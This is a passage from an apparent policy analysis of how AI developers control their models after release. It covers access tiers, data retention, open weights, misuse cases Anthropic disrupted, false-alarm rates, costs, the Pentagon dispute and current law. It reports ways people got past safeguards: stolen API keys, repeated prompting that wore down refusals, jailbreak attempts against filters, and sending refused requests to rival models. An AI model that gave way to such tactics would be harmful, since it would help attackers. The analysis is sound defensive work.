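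The contract also requires the customer to notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access, name a person to watch for insider threats, and maintain a channel for staff to report misconduct. OpenAI may suspend access at its sole discretion without a refund. If someone uses the access in breach of the terms and a third party makes a claim against OpenAI, the customer generally has to cover the cost.

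GPT-Rosalind, a more specialised model for life-science research, has stricter access conditions. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that the first customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, the Allen Institute and the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific. OpenAI reserved the model for organisations that do legitimate research or work to improve human health and have strong security and governance.

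These programmes depend partly on what applicants state about themselves. OpenAI can confirm that a university exists, but it has to take the university's word that someone regularly reviews staff access. Roche's yellow stickers for isotretinoin had the same weakness. Unlike a pharmacist, a developer can compare the approved purpose with later requests, if it can see them.

### What each supply route removes

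| Route | Screen each request? | Look back over past requests? | Know who is typing? | Change or withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | Yes | Yes | The account holder, sometimes verified | Yes |
| API, for a company's own staff | Yes | Yes, while records last | The company, and sometimes the member of staff | Yes |
| API, inside a customer's product | Yes | Yes, while records last | Only a code, if the customer sends one | Yes |
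| Cloud reseller | Yes | Depends on the reseller | Depends on the reseller | Yes, through the reseller |
| Zero-retention contract | Yes | Not directly | As for the route it uses | Yes |
| Open weights | No | No | No | No |

According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the 30-day rule also applies when customers reach the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. But on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, the stored conversations stay with Amazon, and Anthropic's reviewers cannot yet examine flagged ones. Anthropic therefore offers its security programme on Bedrock only to customers it has exempted from retention, whose conversations its reviewers would not read anyway.

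For that programme, Anthropic deals directly with the customer rather than through the reseller. A company that uses Claude through Google's cloud must open an Anthropic account, prove that it controls the Google project, and turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location, steps that ordinary cloud customers do not take.

Under a zero-retention contract, the developer promises not to keep the customer's prompts or the answers after processing a request. Banks, hospitals and law firms often want this because they hold other people's confidential information. The developer can still screen each request as it arrives. For cybersecurity, OpenAI adds a check on individual requests from these customers and may cut off an answer partway through. But the developer cannot check later whether a hundred harmless-looking requests together formed an attack, and its staff cannot read a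 flagged conversation to find out whether the filter was wrong. OpenAI makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which it keeps for manual review because US law requires it to report them.

In August 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed publicly about whether they could sell their strongest models without retaining customers' data. Anthropic required retention, while OpenAI said it could do without it, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes its alternative, Private Safety Processing. Automated software searches for patterns across conversations stored on the customer's own systems, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that OpenAI's staff do not have. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the type and severity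 of the activity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. A customer that thinks the alert is mistaken can choose to show OpenAI the conversation.

Anthropic then announced its own system in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, saying it had designed the system with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. Anthropic's software analyses records kept in the customer's own cloud account. Alerts go to the customer, whose staff investigate, and no Anthropic employee has to look at the records. Until the system is ready, Anthropic allows eligible customers to use its Fable models with zero retention.

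Sending the alert to the customer works well for a bank, which wants to know if an employee is misusing a model or a thief has stolen its credentials. It would work badly for a customer like the dating studio, which would receive the warnings about its own fraud. Anthropic limits that danger by choosing which customers are eligible, and its real-time filters and enforcement systems still apply to those customers. OpenAI's version is safer against a dishonest customer because OpenAI learns that something is wrong, although it has to judge the case from a category and a severity level.

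### Open weights

None of these controls works on a copy of the model that someone else runs. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) explain that later developers can make a model more dangerous by improving its capabilities or by weakening the safeguards its original developer built in. This can happen by accident, for instance when an improvement made for a legitimate purpose also helps criminals. Williams and colleagues think the risk may be greater when the weights are public or the original model is highly capable. The developer of a hosted model can decide which modifications to allow.

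Another company that hosts the open model as a service can screen requests and close accounts much as OpenAI does, but the original developer has no control over that service unless the two have an agreement. Without one, the developer has to do its work before it publishes the weights, and it has three main tools.

A licence can prohibit weapons work or fraud, and can require companies that redistribute the model to pass on the same terms. It gives the developer grounds to sue a company that breaks them. But the developer first has to find out about the breach, and a licence is unlikely to deter a criminal who stays anonymous.

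Removing dangerous material from the training data reduces what the model can do, whereas ordinary safety training mostly changes which requests it refuses. A developer might, for example, leave out detailed papers on making viruses more transmissible. This protection should survive release better than a trained refusal, because undoing a refusal does not give the model knowledge it never had. However, the model also becomes less useful to vaccine researchers who need the same knowledge. Some dangerous facts can still be worked out from ordinary biology that nobody would remove, and a well-resourced group could train the missing material back in.

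Staged release delays an irreversible step, publishing a model's weights. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four steps between February and November 2019, from the smallest version to the largest, and watched for misuse in between. A developer today could instead host a model for some months, watch how people try to use it, and publish the weights only if the results are reassuring. During those months the developer can still change the safeguards or withdraw the model, and other people can fix the weaknesses the model has exposed.

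## Do developers' controls prevent harmful use?

A developer's controls work if they reduce the harm people do with its models. The number of accounts a developer bans is a poor measure of that. Anthropic's millions of bans could reflect good detection, or spammers who open new accounts as fast as the company closes the old ones. Measuring the effect would require comparing harm with and without the controls. That comparison is even harder for AI than it was for isotretinoin, because iPLEDGE had a registry of pregnancies, while much of the evidence on AI misuse comes from developers' own reports on the people they caught.

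### How late the bans came

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which also describes the dating studio, covers operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the most notable cases, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate, but they illustrate how long an operation can last and what its operators do after a ban.

In the hacking cases, much of the damage came before the ban. Extortionists linked to the ShinyHunters gang stole a company's API key during a break-in and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Their break-ins took hours, and in one they went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A lone French-speaking activist used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political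 parties and media. The activist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets and copied, among other things, about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Identity checks do little against this kind of misuse, because the customer Anthropic had accepted was the victim of the theft.

Users keep what the model has already produced after a developer bans them. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude.

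In the clearest success, Anthropic's biology filters stopped a researcher outside the United States from using its stronger models to plan experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. The researcher instead spent several weeks with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The company is judging its own product, but the estimate is plausible because neither model can do expert-level biology.

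In another case, in May 2026, the filter blocked every request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The requests came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts and warned governments and other AI companies, but the operator was back within days, and Claude later helped to edit the project's research write-ups.

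Anthropic can sometimes stop propaganda before it spreads, because it can see the material being written, while social networks see only what is posted. It closed the account of a French advertising agency that had published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites. Few real people seem to have read them, so the ban may have prevented little. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic did have an audience, because a radio station broadcast its material daily. Anthropic found that operation after a tip from outside investigators.

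Apart from one case of copying, none of the misuse Anthropic found involved its Fable or Mythos models, which have its strictest safeguards. This is mildly encouraging, but Mythos had few customers at the time, and Anthropic's report could not include misuse it missed. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and found attackers using AI in the later, harder stages of an attack. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3% of them used AI for offensive tools such as malware. These findings also leave out hackers Anthropic did not catch, who may be more careful.

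### Rare offenders, common false alarms

Even an accurate screen for something rare produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, of which 100 belong to people planning serious harm. Its screen catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 95 malicious accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

These invented rates are close to published ones. In early 2025 Anthropic reported testing filters it had trained to block requests about chemical and biological weapons. On 10,000 artificial attempts to get past the model's refusals, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals of ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points. At that rate, a screen of 10 million accounts would flag 38,000 innocent ones.

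Real misuse can be about as rare as in the example. Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.002% contained requests that broke its election rules (*Preparing for the 2026 US midterms*, 2026). That is about five conversations, so the true rate could easily be half or double. At the measured rate, about 20 in a million conversations would break the rules. The screen in the example would catch 19 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 others.

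A second check helps a great deal if it uses different information from the first. The table starts from the 95 malicious and 10,000 innocent accounts that the first screen flagged. The second checks' error rates are again invented.

| Second check | Malicious accounts still flagged | Innocent accounts still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
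| Another filter that reads the same text, keeps 95% of the malicious accounts and clears half of the innocent ones | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| A reviewer who reads the account's history, keeps 90% and wrongly condemns 2% | 86 | 200 | 30% |
| A reviewer who also checks identity and business documents, keeps 80% and wrongly condemns 0.2% | 76 | 20 | 79% |

The second filter achieves little because whatever caused errors in the first, such as a vaccine researcher's vocabulary, will often cause errors in the second too. The reviewers do much better. At 15 minutes an account, 10,000 reviews would take 2,500 hours, somewhat more than one person's working year, which a large developer can afford. But the reviews must be repeated every time the screen runs, and they require records that may not be available under a zero-retention contract. The strictest check also misses 24 of the 100 malicious accounts,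 compared with five for the first screen alone.

The other way to raise the share of correct flags is to screen a group in which malicious users are more common. Suppose the developer reserves a dangerous capability for approved users, and 10,000 people apply, 50 of them malicious. The original screen would flag about 48 malicious applicants and 10 innocent ones, so more than four in five flags would be correct. This is a strong argument for tiered access, since the improvement does not depend on a better filter.

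Anthropic can ban millions of accounts for spam and be right about most of them because people who open accounts in bulk are common, whereas a screen for would-be poisoners is wrong about nearly everyone it flags because they are so rare. The developer can allow for this by making the first response mild. Delaying 10,000 innocent people's answers by a few seconds is worth it to catch 95 dangerous people, but banning all 10,000 would be hard to defend.

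### What outside testers found

Developers often measure whether a safeguard ran, while outsiders can check whether the user got a good result. The 2026 US midterm elections allow a rough comparison of the two. Before the vote, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more than 600 questions about the elections. Opus searched the web for current information 92% of the time, and Sonnet 95%.

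In October the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI products, including Claude, with questions that voters commonly type into Google. Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% could have made a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. A third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, as were a quarter of Microsoft Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The nonprofit may have tested different Claude models than Anthropic did, but a model can also search the web and repeat an outdated page. *The Washington Post* had six chatbots write more than 3,000 voter guides, and Schaul and Duncan (2026) found in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's partnerships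 with suppliers of election data had not prevented significant errors.

*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR story, covered a dispute between Anthropic and the nonprofit over the nonprofit's test. According to a summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of their work through the API. The nonprofit answered that it had compared Claude's API and web responses and found them similar. If Anthropic is right, a company that builds a voter-information service on the API gets weaker protection than Claude's own app provides, and may not know it. If the nonprofit is right, the app's extra safeguards made little difference to the answers in this test.

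NPR also ran its own test, in which it posed as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter and asked five chatbots to recommend candidates in New York races. All five refused at first, but after two or three prompts, all except Google's Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative. None gave a list to the independent. OpenAI objected that the experiment set out to elicit a particular response and did not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that its lists had responded to criteria in the prompts, and that users ask for voting advice in only about 0.01% of US Claude conversations. Both companies' responses are fair, and the test was small. Developers also put far more effort into refusals about weapons than about candidates. But a refusal that gives way after two or three prompts would hardly slow down someone determined to get an answer.

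### Going elsewhere

A refusal prevents harm only if the person gives up or has to settle for worse help. The developer of the chikungunya platform avoided both by setting it to use a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. In another of Anthropic's cases, a China-based researcher who built targeting software for electronic warfare ran a model on their own network alongside Claude. How much a refusal achieves therefore depends on how good the alternatives are, including open-weight models.

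Open-weight models are very good at some tasks. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and planned to release its weights in early November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The gap is wider in hacking, where Moonshot says its model remains behind the best closed models.

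Moonshot also tried to limit the harm before release by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. On its test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained on the uncut data solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, 33.3%. The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

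The cuts have even less effect on what attackers can get. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, higher than the model Moonshot released, and attackers can download it instead. Had Moonshot released the version without the cuts, the best score among these open models would have risen to 90.5%. On this test, the cuts met Moonshot's stated aim of not pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, but they could not lower those limits. The benefit would be larger if every open-weight developer made similar cuts, but a single company has little reason to go first.

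Open models are less convenient for criminals than those scores suggest. Some are too large to run on a personal computer. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts K3.1 Pro in the class of models with 3 trillion parameters. At one byte each, these would fill about 3,000 gigabytes of memory, roughly a hundred times what a good laptop has. Most people who want to use it will need a hosting service or rented servers, whose providers can refuse customers. The people Anthropic banned also kept coming back. The chikungunya platform's operator already had access to a permissive competitor but still went to considerable trouble to regain access to Claude, presumably because they thought it was better for the rest of the work.

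The gap between hosted and open models also depends on how well developers protect hosted models from being copied. Anthropic accuses Moonshot, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). A company can copy a model by training its own on the original's answers. If it then publishes the weights, it gives everyone some of the original's abilities, including people the original developer banned.

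### How much does the model add?

Controls can prevent only the harm that a model adds to what people could do without it. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported that chatbots correctly debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. Morgan Wack, a researcher NPR interviewed, argued that the fair comparison was with search engines, which were never neutral either. The same kind of comparison applies to misuse, since a fraudster can still use templates and a phone without a chatbot.

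AI seems to help hackers a good deal. Anthropic found no attack that depended on an entirely new technique, but AI agents did the searching, coding and sorting that used to take a team. The activist who got into 14 organisations worked alone. There is no control group, so nobody can say how many the activist would have reached without Claude.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks together modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Participants received objectives but no protocols, and had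 to work out which materials to ask for.

Only nine people finished all three core tasks, four of the 77 with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is consistent with AI cutting the chance of finishing to a quarter of what it was without AI, or raising it more than two and a half times. On the individual tasks, the AI group did better in four out of five, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

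The models in this trial ran without their safety filters, so the trial helps estimate how much the filters could have prevented. At most, a filter that blocked all of the AI's help would have lowered participants' results to those of the internet group. The best estimate is that this would have reduced a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 30%, but it might have made no difference. In the summer of 2025, the difficulty of laboratory work was probably a bigger obstacle for people with no training than any refusal by a model.

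This is much weaker evidence about late 2026. Models have improved a lot since the trial, and its participants were mostly undergraduates, whereas the people in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists with laboratories. Anthropic says tests clearly showed that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer give that assurance. Repeating the trial with current models, and adding a third group whose models kept their filters on, would directly measure how much the filters prevent.

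## What do the controls cost, and why do customers resist them?

A control can be expensive even if it prevents no harm. The developer pays for computers and reviewers, while its customers put up with delays, mistaken refusals and less privacy. Customers also come to depend on a supplier that can cut them off or limit what they do. In 2026, worry about this dependence led to an open conflict between Anthropic and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.

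### Computing and staff

Filters use computing power because a second model has to read the first model's inputs and outputs. The filters against chemical and biological weapons that Anthropic tested in early 2025 increased the computing needed to run the protected model by 23.7%. By January 2026, the company had a version that added about 1% and wrongly refused about one harmless request in 2,000.

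Human review does not get cheaper as quickly. Reviewing 10,000 flagged accounts would take 2,500 hours, which at $100 an hour would cost a developer $250,000 each time it ran the screen. Anthropic could easily afford that, but it is a large sum for a start-up.

No large developer seems to have published what it spends on safeguards, so the closest figures come from banks, which have had to verify customers and report suspicious payments for decades. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2020 that 11 banks had each spent between about $14,000 and $21 million on complying with these rules in 2018. On average, 29% of the money went on verifying customers' identities and 28% on reporting suspicious and other activity. Compliance cost each of the four smallest banks about 2% of its operating expenses, and each of the three largest less than 1%.

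The comparison with banks is loose, because banks follow detailed law and AI developers mostly write their own rules. But much of the cost is fixed in both industries. A developer needs a way to check passports whether it has a thousand customers or a million, so the same duty would probably be a greater burden for small developers.

Small customers are at a disadvantage too. The second tier of Anthropic's cybersecurity programme is closed to freelance testers, and firms that qualify can wait more than two weeks for access. A test of a client's network may last only a week or two, so a small firm could lose the job while it waits.

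### Mistaken refusals and bans

In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that Claude refused some of its requests. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not the version Anthropic makes for government. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to allow uses that suited the CDC's mission. A national health agency can get that kind of help, but a small laboratory with the same questions may have to use another model.

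Bans are harder on people than refusals because they cut off all access at once. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026, so at least that many were mistakes.

An appeal can also fail when the customer is right. In the best-known example, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin in 2021 because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. Google's software flagged the photographs as child abuse, and Google reported him and closed his account, so he lost his email, contacts and phone service. The police investigated and found no crime, but *The New York Times* reported in 2022 that Google still refused to reopen the account. Google had good reason to look for such images, and even a careful reviewer might have flagged these, but keeping the ban after the police had cleared him is harder to defend.

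Some customers lose access because of who owns them. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by businesses based in places it does not support, such as China, even if they operated elsewhere. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help the security services, and that they could use Claude to improve rival models or for military work. The ban applied regardless of conduct, so a Singapore subsidiary lost access even if it had done nothing wrong.

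An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the company expected to lose revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The Chinese developer Zhipu quickly offered former Claude customers free usage and help moving to its own model. Anthropic did not reverse the policy, but the dating studio's use of proxy services suggests that some of the people Anthropic wanted to exclude kept using Claude.

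### Identity documents and stored conversations

A customer who sends a passport photograph to a developer has to trust everyone who stores it. In October 2025, the chat service Discord announced that hackers might have obtained the identity photographs of about 70,000 users, who had sent them to prove their age. An outside contractor had handled the photographs. AI developers can reduce this danger by deleting documents soon after a check, but they then have less information to identify a banned customer who tries to return.

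Stored conversations carry a similar risk, and the developer cannot always keep its promise to delete them. In May 2025, a judge hearing a copyright case by *The New York Times* and other publishers against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its commitments to users, who were not parties to the case. The obligation to keep new conversations lasted until late September. The order did not cover business customers with zero-retention contracts, because OpenAI did not store their conversations.

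A hospital or law firm can therefore reasonably want more than a promise of confidentiality. Anthropic also had a good reason for its 30-day retention rule, since it cannot detect some attacks without records. About two months after the rule took effect, OpenAI advertised that it did not need such a rule. Anthropic then restored zero retention for eligible customers while it built a system that lets customers keep the records themselves. It designed that system with its customers, so it was probably responding to their complaints as well as to OpenAI.

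Large banks benefited most. Anthropic decides who is eligible, and a small business is less likely to have a security team that can investigate its own alerts.

### The Pentagon's contract

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 they have had access to Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 the Department of War signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting", as Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, using documents The Intercept obtained in a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

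Anthropic gave the military more freedom than it gave other customers. Its terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The facts about how these limits worked come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which Judge Rita Lin decided the first of Anthropic's two lawsuits.

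Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either limit. Once it had delivered a model, it could not see the Department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the scoring software could not block anything.

In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every contract for AI services include similar wording. Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

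### Anthropic's reasons and the Department's

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human involvement, given how grave a mistake would be. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He offered to help the Department move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

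The Department's argument was partly about authority. Hegseth held that elected officials and the law should decide how the military uses its tools, and that no supplier should have a veto. Thayer (2026) made a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and refuse to do business with it, but objected to an essential supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

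The Department's other concern was reliability. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. A commander in the middle of an operation could hardly wait for that. Michael also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports in the case identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, and the contractor as Palantir, which makes software for the military. Amodei told the Department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

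The reliability argument is strong for a hosted model, which the developer can change or withdraw in the middle of a task, but much weaker for a fixed copy on the Department's own systems. The authority argument applies in both cases, but it only supports buying from another supplier, which Amodei had offered to help with, and the Department went further than that.

### The punishment

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label the government had typically reserved for companies from hostile countries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic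 publicly refused on 26 February.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, under two laws. The Department then gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Claude. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

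Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, which reached opposite results.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Department used | A 2010 military procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
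| Decision | Struck down the designation, 27 August 2026 | Upheld the designation 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |

Judge Lin found that the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. The Department's remaining argument was that it had lost trust in Anthropic, largely because of the company's public criticism. She concluded that the government had retaliated unlawfully and set aside the orders to other agencies and contractors, but she did not require the Department to buy Claude.

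The appeals court's majority took a broader view of control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic cannot access a copy it has delivered, but it trains each new version, and the Department has to keep upgrading. The majority also thought the Department could cut ties completely and did not have to examine every contractor's use of Claude. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Katsas's warning that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

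Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deception and subversion, and that Congress had not meant it to apply to a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. She warned that, under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between giving in and being labeled a national security threat.

A post-sale duty relies on a developer being able to change how its model behaves. In this case, the two judges in the majority treated that ability as a reason to exclude the developer from military supply. A developer that must keep this control to satisfy one part of government could therefore lose another part as a customer.

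Both rulings could face years of appeals. The San Francisco ruling did not end the exclusion, because the designation under the 2018 law remained. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argues that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, since it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

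### Which customers left

Some customers left Anthropic because of the government's response, not because of Claude's limits. One business partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its Food and Drug Administration work. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the risks of being associated with it. Trade associations told Judge Lin that contractors were having to rebuild products that contained Claude. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

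Anthropic estimated that if the courts let all the measures stand, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence-related customers and several billion dollars of its 2026 revenue. But Judge Lin suspended most of the measures on 26 March. Anthropic made the estimate while asking a court for help, though the government did not rebut it.

The courts disagreed about how serious the damage was. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It called the danger to Anthropic a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In San Francisco the government argued that Anthropic's valuation had risen, but Judge Lin attributed the rise to her suspension of the measures.

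The government did not give up Anthropic's technology entirely. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model for cybersecurity. The White House held talks with Amodei that month about working together on it.

### Does competition weaken restrictions?

Competition gave the Department much of its bargaining power. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. In a leaked staff memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater". He was writing as an angry competitor, and the details needed to judge his claim are not public.

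One version of the Department's agreement with OpenAI called for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). OpenAI said that this was the Department's draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the signed contract does not contain it. However, none of the released papers was marked as a draft, and a government lawyer confirmed that this version was the signed contract, then told The Intercept a few hours later to disregard the confirmation. If OpenAI's account is right, a developer can refuse some of what a very large customer asks for and still win the contract.

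The evidence so far suggests that competition weakens a restriction mainly when it burdens customers and a rival sells something nearly as good without it. Anthropic's data retention rule met both conditions, and the company changed it within months. The Pentagon could also go to rivals, but Anthropic kept its two limits and accepted the loss. It could do so because the military was one customer among many and Anthropic considered the limits essential to its purpose. A smaller developer that sold mostly to the government would have found it much harder to refuse.

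A developer that refuses a customer's demand can be surer of upholding its own principles than of protecting the public. If the Department uses another company's model for the surveillance that Anthropic refused to support, the refusal has prevented that surveillance only to the extent that the other model is worse at it.

The best commercial argument for a duty that binds every developer is that it would stop customers from playing one developer off against another, and would spare a careful company the loss of business that Anthropic risked. But the US government, which would have to write and enforce such a rule for American developers, is also a customer, and its largest department spent 2026 trying to buy AI with fewer restrictions.

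## What does the law already require after release?

Congress has passed no general law on what AI developers must do after release. The EU's AI Act and laws in California and New York do set such rules, which mostly require developers to watch for certain dangers and report certain accidents. None of these laws requires developers to find out who their customers are or what those customers are building. Anthropic and OpenAI vet customers for their strongest cybersecurity models under their own policies.

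| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the developer has to do after release | Must it control customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | In force | Keep its documentation current | No |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Monitor, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Only if the risk cannot be made acceptable in another way |
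| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Report critical incidents and follow its own published safety framework | Only if its framework promises this |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California, with a shorter deadline | As in California |
| US export controls | In force | Stop supplying a model when the Commerce Department requires it | Yes |
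| US early-access framework | Voluntary | Nothing, because it applies before release | No |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Not law | Comply if a new regulator blocks its model | Not directly |
| Duty to warn under US tort law | In force in many states | Warn of a serious danger it learns of after the sale | No |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Due in national law on 9 December 2026 | Compensate people injured by a defect, including one that arises while it still controls the product | No, but keeping control extends its liability |

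### Documentation and monitoring

The AI Act's lightest duties cover every general-purpose model on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as amended in July 2026, a provider (the Act's word for a developer) must keep technical documentation up to date for regulators and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. If a developer learned that its safety filters weaken in long conversations, it would probably have to tell a toymaker that uses the model, but nobody would have to tell the parents. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties, unless the model is among the most capable. Article 53 does not require anyone to monitor how customers use a model or to report accidents.

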